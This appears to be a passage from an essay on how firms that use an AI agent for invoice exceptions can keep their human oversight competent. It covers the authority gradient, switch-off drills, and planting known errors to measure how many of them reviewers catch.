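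Newcomers may also find it hard to contradict the agent. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for a gap in rank or experience so large that the junior person doesn't speak up. They apply it to agents that give each other instructions, but a new clerk could be just as reluctant to challenge software that is nearly always right. Formal permission to overrule the agent may not help much unless managers react well when a newcomer does so and turns out to be wrong.

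### Switching the agent off on purpose

A firm can test whether it could manage without its agent by turning the agent off for a day. If 1,000 exceptions arrive in a month with 20 working days, that is about 50 a day. Ten clerks would have five each, which would take less than two hours at 20 minutes a case. If the firm has since cut its staff to two clerks, each would have 25, which would take more than eight hours even if they work as fast as they used to. The test would reveal this shortage while the firm can still turn the agent back on.

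It can also uncover smaller problems, such as nobody in the office still having permission to post a payment. The firm should start on a quiet day and warn its suppliers that some payments may be late.

The support company's outages show that this kind of test can be informative, but they don't show that an occasional day without software keeps people in practice. One day a quarter is probably too little, so a rehearsal can't replace regular manual work. Canada's government could have learned from a similar test before it launched Phoenix, but it cancelled the trial run.

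### Measuring whether reviewers notice errors

A firm can directly measure how well its reviewers detect errors by planting some among the agent's finished cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries". Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage.

Suppose a firm plants 50 known errors among its invoices and a reviewer catches 35, or 70 per cent. Because 50 is a small sample, the reviewer's usual catch rate for such errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 81 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval).

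If an agent makes 100 errors a month and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, 20 get through. If detection falls to 40 per cent, 60 get through, three times as many. But reviewers also report only 40 errors instead of 80, so a manager who sees only the reports would think the agent had become twice as reliable.

Organisations can tell the difference by planting errors. If reviewers catch 70 real errors in a month and 70 per cent of the planted ones, the agent probably made about 100 errors, and 30 got through. Using the ends of the confidence interval for the catch rate, the total could be anywhere from about 86 to 124, so between 16 and 54 errors got through. This estimate is rough, but better than assuming that reviewers caught everything.

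Planting 50 errors in each period would be enough to detect a fall in the share caught from 80 to 40 per cent, but not from 80 to 70. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the smaller fall, the firm would need to plant about 290 errors in each period. A small office could combine the results of all its reviewers or compare whole years.

The average can also hide a serious weakness. A reviewer who catches 35 of 50 planted errors might spot all ten duplicate invoices but only two of the ten with altered supplier bank details, a common form of fraud. The planted errors should therefore include several types, with more of those that would cost the firm most. They should also resemble the agent's own mistakes, because the firm will overestimate its reviewers if the planted errors are easier to spot. The firm also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss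 before it pays the invoices.

Planting errors may make reviewers more alert, since they now have something to find. That is useful, but it means the measured detection rate applies only while the firm keeps planting errors. The test also covers only detection. To measure the rest of oversight competence, the firm can ask reviewers to explain each error they catch and say how they would correct it.

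Other signs are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as many cases. This could mean that they have stopped reading or that they have become better at the job. If reviewers disagree with the agent less often, that is also ambiguous, because the agent may have improved.

All these measures involve watching people at work, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could reuse the data to judge individual performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to look for whatever the planted errors have in common instead of reading the invoices. A firm can reduce this risk by varying the errors and by giving reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or more training.
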